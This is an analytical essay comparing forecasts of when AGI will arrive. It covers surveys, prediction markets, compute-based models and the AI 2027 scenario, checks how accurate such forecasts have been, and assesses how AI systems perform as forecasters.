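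Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40% (50% of 80%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). This is halfway between their conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it falls in 2057 or 2058 if the probability is spread evenly between those years.

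The unconditional median depends on the chance that AGI arrives. It would be about 2053 if that chance were 90% and about 2063 if it were 70%. The superforecasters' unconditional median must also be later than 2047, and is probably in the mid-2050s if their forecast has a similar spread.

These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. Imagine a panel of three:

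| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2065 | 25% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 2050 | 50% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 2035 | 75% | 71% |

In this hypothetical panel, as in the real one, the median chance that AGI arrives is 80% and the median year, if it does, is 2050. Multiplying 80% by 50% for arrival by the median year suggests a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the median panellist gives a 30% chance. Multiplying the medians can also give too low an estimate, and only the individual answers would show whether the estimate for the real panel is too high or too low.

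The institute asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear way to resolve but makes it a forecast of other people's opinions. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks that colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2045.

Questions like this are easy to misreport. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, describes an earlier question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that a "rapid" scenario had come closest. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from the blogger titotal. Someone can expect 23% of a panel to hold a view and still think the view has almost no chance of being right. Answers to the AGI question are probabilities, so they don't have that problem,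 but they are still probabilities of a majority on the panel.

### Two surveys with easier milestones

Researchers give earlier dates when the milestone is easier. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks that people do for pay. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068).

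A much newer survey used an even easier milestone: AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such AI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 46.6% chose two years or sooner and 66% chose five years or sooner, so the median answer is in the three-to-five-year group. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error on the 46.6% is about ten points either way, so the median could easily have been two years.

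More than half of the same researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have said both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is already here or at most five years away. The two answers are consistent if these researchers expect the breakthrough soon, but they show that people who doubt current methods don't always expect AGI to arrive late.

### All the dates together

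The table lists the forecasts from earliest to latest. Interest rates are missing because they don't give a median date.

| Who forecast | Milestone | Date asked | Median | Conditional on arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI Futures forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No, but assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2027 | No |
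| Kalshi traders | Any company announces AGI | June 2026 | Mid-2028 | No |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | A wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | Three to five years away | No |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | General AI | October 2026 | November 2030 | No |
| Kwa's model for METR | 99% of AI research automated | 2026 | 2032 | No |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, default inputs | Transformative AI | 2023 | 2036 | No |
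| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2022 | 2040 (2050 in her 2020 report) | No |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 | No |
| Davidson's model | All cognitive tasks automated | 2023 | 2043 (about 2030 with newer inputs) | No |
| Conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks | 2018 | 2043 | No |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Nearly all non-physical work | April and May 2026 | 2047 | Yes, on arrival before 2100 |
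| Experts on the panel | Nearly all non-physical work | April and May 2026 | 2050 (about 2057 without the condition) | Yes, on arrival before 2100 |
| Conference attendees | 99% of paid tasks | 2018 | 2068 | No |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 | No |

Metaculus's date for general AI is about 11 years before the researchers' date for HLMI and about 27 years before the expert panel's unconditional date. At least five things could contribute to these gaps. Their effects overlap, so they can't be added up.

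### What the milestone and its wording explain

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is the best available measure of how much wording alone can change a forecast. AI Impacts assigns the questions to respondents at random, so the two groups should hold the same views about AI on average, and the two milestones are almost the same. In the latest survey, the forecast dates were still 56 years apart, five times the gap between the Metaculus and HLMI dates.

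The 11-year gap on its own is therefore not evidence that the Metaculus crowd and AI researchers disagree about AI. Wording may not explain the whole gap, and may even have narrowed it. Metaculus users might also have given a different date if their question had mentioned occupations.

Real differences between milestones can also be large. In the 2018 survey, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years to the estimate. The gap between Metaculus's weak and general questions is only about three years, though the two questions don't have exactly the same forecasters.

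The expert panel's date is harder to explain this way. The panel's AGI only has to do non-physical work and can cost up to five times as much as a person, so it should arrive before HLMI. (A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th-percentile professional in the question itself but still excludes physical work.) But the panel's unconditional date is about 15 years later than the researchers' date for HLMI. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree might account for a few of those years, but probably not all 15.

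### What the conditions and the framing explain

The expert panel's estimate of 2050 is conditional on arrival before 2100, which makes the gap between it and Metaculus's estimate of November 2030 look seven or eight years smaller. The gap appears to be 19 years, but it is about 27 on a like-for-like basis.

Other conditions are harder to measure. Suppose a researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisrupted, and a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent it. The unconditional chance by 2047 would be 45%. On most timelines it would reach 50% only a few years later, but a researcher who thought war or a ban likely would have to push the date back much further.

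In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asking for years instead of probabilities moved the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the 11 years between the Metaculus and HLMI dates. If the survey had only given fixed probabilities and asked for years, its published date would have been 2040. Metaculus forecasters instead draw a whole probability curve, and no one seems to have tested which of the survey's two question formats this resembles more.

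### What the choice of people explains

The panel's experts and superforecasters answered the same question at the same time, and their dates differ by three years. Forecasting platforms hope to attract people like superforecasters, so this suggests that general forecasting skill doesn't explain why Metaculus's date is so much earlier. The people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus may be more interested in AI, or more convinced that AGI is close.

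AI researchers' forecasts vary with their background. In 2023, those who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general conferences.

The AI Impacts sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents. These researchers presumably expect HLMI sooner than others do, but including them wouldn't change the result much unless there were a lot of them. If the sample grew by a tenth and every new respondent was certain of HLMI by 2042, the combined chance by that year would rise from 50% to only 55%.

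Differences between groups are small compared with the differences within them. On Adamczewski's combined measure, the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. Few of them seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot".

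### What the age of the answers explains

The latest answers to AI Impacts' survey were nearly two years old by November 2026, so they predated most reasoning models, the long-running coding agents of 2026 and METR's study of Anthropic.

Between the surveys of autumn 2023 and December 2024, the HLMI date moved five years earlier in about 14 months. Another 23 months at that pace would bring it to 2034 by November 2026 and close most of the gap with Metaculus, but the pace has varied far too much for this estimate to be reliable. The date moved one year in the six years before 2022 and then 13 years in the next year, a rate at which the projected date would already have passed.

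Answers to the survey's more concrete questions also make the 13-year jump look less reliable. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave dates for the same 32 tasks. On average, the dates moved only one year earlier, and eleven moved later. Either researchers became much more optimistic about whatever the tasks leave out, or their mood changed after the launch of ChatGPT and affected their answers to the broad HLMI question but not their answers about particular tasks.

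The expert panel shows that recent surveys don't always give early dates. Its date is from spring 2026, and the experts' views had changed little over the previous year. In summer 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

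### Different beliefs about speed

Some of the gap must therefore come from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. One question in the panel's eighth survey isolates this disagreement fairly well, because it uses a milestone that model builders also use. The question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

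The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Horizons would reach eight hours in early 2027 if they double every four months, or in autumn 2027 if they double every seven. So the experts' date is about three years later than the trend implies, even though the milestone is worded the same way.

The three-year difference is small, but it would grow at longer time horizons. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 means a doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach one work-year, Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder, in about 2043. With a doubling every four months, it would do so in late 2029. Expecting slower progress could therefore be enough by itself to produce a 14-year gap between forecasts.

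The panel's other answers make this less certain. The median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Growth would then have to slow sharply for the eight-hour mark to take until 2030. The experts may expect that, or they may not have checked one answer against the other. METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so most of the growth the experts expected for the year had already happened.

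### RAND's comparison, checked against its sources

In their early 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues compared market and model forecasts of AGI in the 2030s with an expert survey that gave 2047. They disclose that language models wrote most of the text, while the researchers directed the work and checked every reference. They also list the kinds of mistakes they corrected, including drafts that "conflated distinct concepts", though a few mistakes of that kind remain.

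The RAND report gives two different definitions of HLMI. Its summary correctly describes the 2023 survey's milestone as machines that outperform people at every task. Later, the report defines HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and cites the 2023 survey for the results. That wording comes from the 2012–2013 questionnaire in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. This standard is much easier to meet, so a reader who applies it to the 2023 survey's date of 2047 will think AI researchers are much more sceptical than they are.

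The mix-up also hides how much opinion has changed. The median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040 for the easier version of HLMI. In 2023, the median answer to the same kind of fixed-probability question was 2043 for the harder version. The dates are almost the same, but by 2023 researchers expected a much more capable machine at about that time.

The RAND report also says that framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, but the survey it relies on found a difference of 17 years. One of the report's footnotes puts the Metaculus forecasts at about 2030, while a later chapter puts them at about 2033. The 2030 date matched the Metaculus median in early 2025, before it moved later.

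None of these errors affects the main comparison. The survey gave 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey, and AI Impacts had released no newer results when RAND published. Metaculus's forecast was close to 2033 at the time, though Kalshi's contracts on an announcement had a median in 2028. The date for compute-based models was more selective, since Cotra's and Davidson's original medians were 2050 and 2043, and only later revisions and reruns with faster growth bring them to 2040 or earlier.

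By November 2026 the estimates were in the same order, but most of the dates had changed. The Metaculus median had moved earlier, to November 2030, and AI Impacts had published an estimate of 2042, so the gap between them had narrowed from about 14 years to 11. "The 2030s" no longer describes the models' estimates well, because the AI Futures forecasters estimate 2027. The expert panel's estimate of 2050 is the main new evidence that a large gap remains, because its members answered after RAND's report and were asked about an easier milestone than HLMI.

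The forecasting methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they argue that agreement between methods makes the shift towards earlier dates more meaningful. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and the people who choose inputs for models all watch the same product launches and read many of the same forecasts, so a year of impressive progress can move all their estimates at once. The estimates also don't always move together. Between March and July 2026, for example, Metaculus's date for general AI barely changed while the AI Futures forecasters brought theirs forward.

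## How accurate these sources have been

Nobody can score a forecast of the AGI date yet, because people don't agree that AGI has arrived. Forecasts whose dates have passed, such as Moravec's for 2010, are a poor guide to today's methods because most were informal and had vague targets. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed.

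Some related forecasts can already be checked. Platforms and panels have asked many questions about AI that resolve within a few years. Model builders have to predict spending and algorithmic progress, and Cotra's 2020 figures for both were too low. Some model builders also publish dates for milestones on the way to AGI.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose Carla and Dev forecast the same 20 questions. Carla gives 80% to ten events, of which eight happen, and 20% to the other ten, of which two happen. Dev gives 50% to all 20, and ten happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Carla's forecasts are much more useful.

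The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Carla scores 0.16 and Dev scores 0.25. If Carla had been overconfident and said 95% and 5% instead, she would have scored 0.18 on the same outcomes.

Measuring calibration takes many questions, and AGI will arrive at most once. If it arrives in 2029, that alone won't show whether a forecaster who gave that year a 25% chance was too sceptical or reasonable.

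### Metaculus on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, partly to answer a claim that its forecasts were close to chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, where lower is better and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who said either 29% or 71% every time would have scored about the same as the crowd, so the forecasts contained some information but not a lot. A second Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182.

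The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The score for these questions is the average of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether an event will happen by March or by April. The crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat curve.

*Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found that Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects, and a reader who checked later got 0.092. AI questions may be harder. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on the 64 AI questions nearly a quarter of the time.

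Neither score shows whether the crowd expects AI to improve too quickly or too slowly. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked for such a bias in 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. There was none overall, but only because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

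This could mean that AI gets better at tests faster than it affects anything else, but Prieto doubts that all the questions were relevant. Those on computing power, for example, were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. This is mildly encouraging, but the median forecast date for the general AI question is still four years away.

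### Market prices

Real-money markets have a mixed record against skilled forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months with the help of AI. Unless he was extraordinarily lucky, some of Kalshi's prices must have been badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that he doesn't expect to repeat it, because easy profits on Kalshi are limited.

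On average, though, market prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasters the current market price along with some of its questions. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, most of whom would have done better to copy the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 scored worse than the price and that none reliably beat it. The two findings are compatible, since a trader can pick out the few prices that look wrong, while ForecastBench averages over many questions. (Its questions come from four public platforms, so these aren't all real-money prices.)

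A market's overall calibration isn't enough to judge the price of an AGI contract, because prices usually become more accurate as settlement approaches. Suppose 1,000 contracts cost 10 cents the day before they settled, and 100 of them paid out. Another 50 cost 10 cents four years before they settled, and two of them paid out. Overall, 9.7% paid out, which looks well calibrated, but only 4% of those priced four years ahead did. The cost of tying up money for years should cause this kind of error.

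Judging Kalshi's 2031 contract therefore requires knowing how well calibrated prices are four or more years before settlement. The final prices of settled contracts help very little, because the outcome is usually almost certain by then.

### Experts and superforecasters

The best comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose 169 participants answered the same questions. So far 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

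| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would fit them about 65 times as well as the superforecasters' (the product of the four ratios). But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four. If they were a single result, the experts' advantage would be only two- to fourfold.

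Over all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Some forecasts of technological progress were too high. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule, and the median of all the forecasts, though considerably more accurate, still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to models that extend trends in compute or time horizons, though the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

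A newer result is consistent with those from the four AI questions. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

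That result was five problems solved out of 15, a set so small that a model able to solve anywhere from about 15% to 58% of such problems might plausibly get the same score. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post also pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. The experts were too cautious, but five solved problems are weak evidence that the result came four years early.

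### The grade for *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had leading companies reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that in October, after six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

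*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was far behind, reaching only 74.5% by mid-2025 when the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%.

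The grade depends a lot on the weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction and then across them, which gave 58 to 66%, depending on the kind of average. They think this is a better indicator than counting every prediction equally, which gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if one category had six predictions that all came true on time and another had a single prediction running at a fifth of the predicted pace, the average over categories would be 60% and the average over predictions would be 89%.

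The choice can shift the implied dates by a year or more. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table lengthens the time from April 2025 to match each pace.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | Around the start of 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
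| 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

These dates are based on a constant pace. Accounting for slower growth in compute and staff moved the dates for a 65% pace to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

One part of the grade depends on whether progress is compared with the original model or with the published curve, which contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve. Critics who use the curve and defenders who use the model can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

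The authors' median dates were already later than the story's, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that their timelines were too short. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 fits a pace of 65 to 75% quite well. The grade measures how closely events matched the first nine months of one fast story, and the authors did the grading themselves.

### Which way the errors run

The sources haven't all been wrong in the same direction.

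| Forecast | Subject | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prieto's Metaculus questions, from 2019 | Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Prieto's Metaculus questions, from 2019 | Computing power and research papers | Too high |
| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency | Too low |
| Tournament experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad | Too low |
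| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's valuation, coding speed-up | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's revenue | Slightly too low |
| Survey of forecasters, 2025 | Benchmarks overall | About right |
| Survey of forecasters, 2025 | Revenue of leading AI companies | Too low by about half |
| Survey of forecasters, 2025 | Public attention to AI | Too high |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | Hard programming problems | Too low |

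The survey results come from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%.

General forecasters and broad panels of experts have mostly underestimated benchmark progress, while people who already expected very fast progress have sometimes overestimated it. Since 2025, forecasters have underestimated revenue more consistently than any other measure. No single correction, such as moving each date five years earlier, would suit every source.

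Astral Codex Ten argues that the usual forecasting methods may not work for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly if a big idea such as scaling laws turns out to be right. It lists, among other failures, a mid-2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. The other explanation is that forecasters have been unlucky once. AI's abilities rise together, so a single period of faster-than-expected progress from 2022 to 2026 would make dozens of forecasts look wrong.

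### From benchmarks to an AGI date

Even if forecasters consistently underestimate progress on benchmarks, that might be only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a "fast" world, where AGI arrives by 2032, and a 70% chance of a "slow" one, where it doesn't. AI then passes a benchmark earlier than expected. If the chance of that was 60% in the fast world and 20% in the slow one, the probability of the fast world rises to 56%. But if developers can train for the benchmark in either world, the chances might be 50% and 40%, and the probability rises only to 35%.

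A surprising benchmark result matters most when the benchmark is hard to pass without the abilities that AGI needs. A surprising score on a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU is probably weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. A model that finished month-long projects for real customers would be much stronger evidence.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. It didn't report the same test for AGI dates. One question will provide a partial check in 2030: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

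### When agreement counts as evidence

How much agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates, as Sarma and colleagues think it does, depends almost entirely on how independent the methods are. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of *s* years, and *c* is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their average is

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*).

If four forecasts are each typically off by ten years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by five years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically off by 8.4 years, and averaging a thousand such forecasts would only reduce that to 7.7.

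Nobody has measured the correlation between forecasts of AGI dates, but it is probably high, since forecasters read one another's work and several models use the same Epoch AI growth rates. A shared source can also spread mistakes, such as the outdated chip prices that many superforecasters took from Wikipedia in 2022. The compute-based models provide especially weak independent evidence, because few people build them and, according to Sarma and colleagues, outside researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results.

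Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target that chip companies planned around. Similarly, if investors put more money into data centres because they expect AGI soon, a model that extrapolates spending will give an earlier date. The model's forecast would then match the investors' expectations partly because their spending influenced it.

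If the sources were independent, there would be signs that people could check. Forecasters would record their dates before seeing anyone else's, as when Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from competing AI systems. Two teams would build models from separately collected data and still get similar dates. Most importantly, the sources' errors on resolved questions would be unrelated, so when experts underestimated a benchmark score, markets or models would be about as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. The table of errors gives a little evidence of this, since *AI 2027* overestimated progress on some of the measures where others had underestimated it. An agreement between the AI Futures forecasters and the expert panel would therefore be worth taking seriously, but their dates are currently decades apart.

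Bond yields are arguably more independent than most sources, because the people who set them have other concerns and a great deal of money at stake. The yields don't clearly support forecasts of early AGI, but they don't rule it out.

### AI forecasters

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events due by September. The AI systems use ordinary language models inside software that searches the news, divides up the research and combines several answers.

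A forecaster's result in one Cup is weak evidence of skill, because each Cup has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten noted that partway through the summer contest, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in it again, along with two of the AIs, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

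| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2026 the teams answered 99 questions, and the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result for the summer, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI was statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. AI forecasters have almost certainly caught up with very good humans on questions about the next few months.

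There is much less evidence for questions that take longer to resolve. The spring comparison covered events from January to May. Most ForecastBench questions haven't resolved, and the ones that have tend to be the shortest-term, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but a benchmark only a few years old can't yet have results for questions that take decades to resolve.

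Asking several AIs doesn't make a forecast reliable. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The two systems may agree because they use similar language models and draw on much of the same material, and nobody will know whether they were right until 2040. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help either. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten, because the weaker forecasters lowered the team's score.

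AI forecasters may be particularly bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have underestimated it, as human forecasters have. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that instructing an AI to assume short timelines doesn't help, because the AI raises all its forecasts about AI without working out what short timelines would lead to.

Developers can test an AI forecaster on past events by limiting it to older information, which they can't do with a person. In principle, a capable model trained only on text from before 1991 could forecast the following 30 years in an afternoon. Any later text in its training data, even a stray mention of smartphones, would reveal part of the answer. A good result would still leave some doubt about the model's AGI forecasts, because nothing like AGI appeared in those 30 years.
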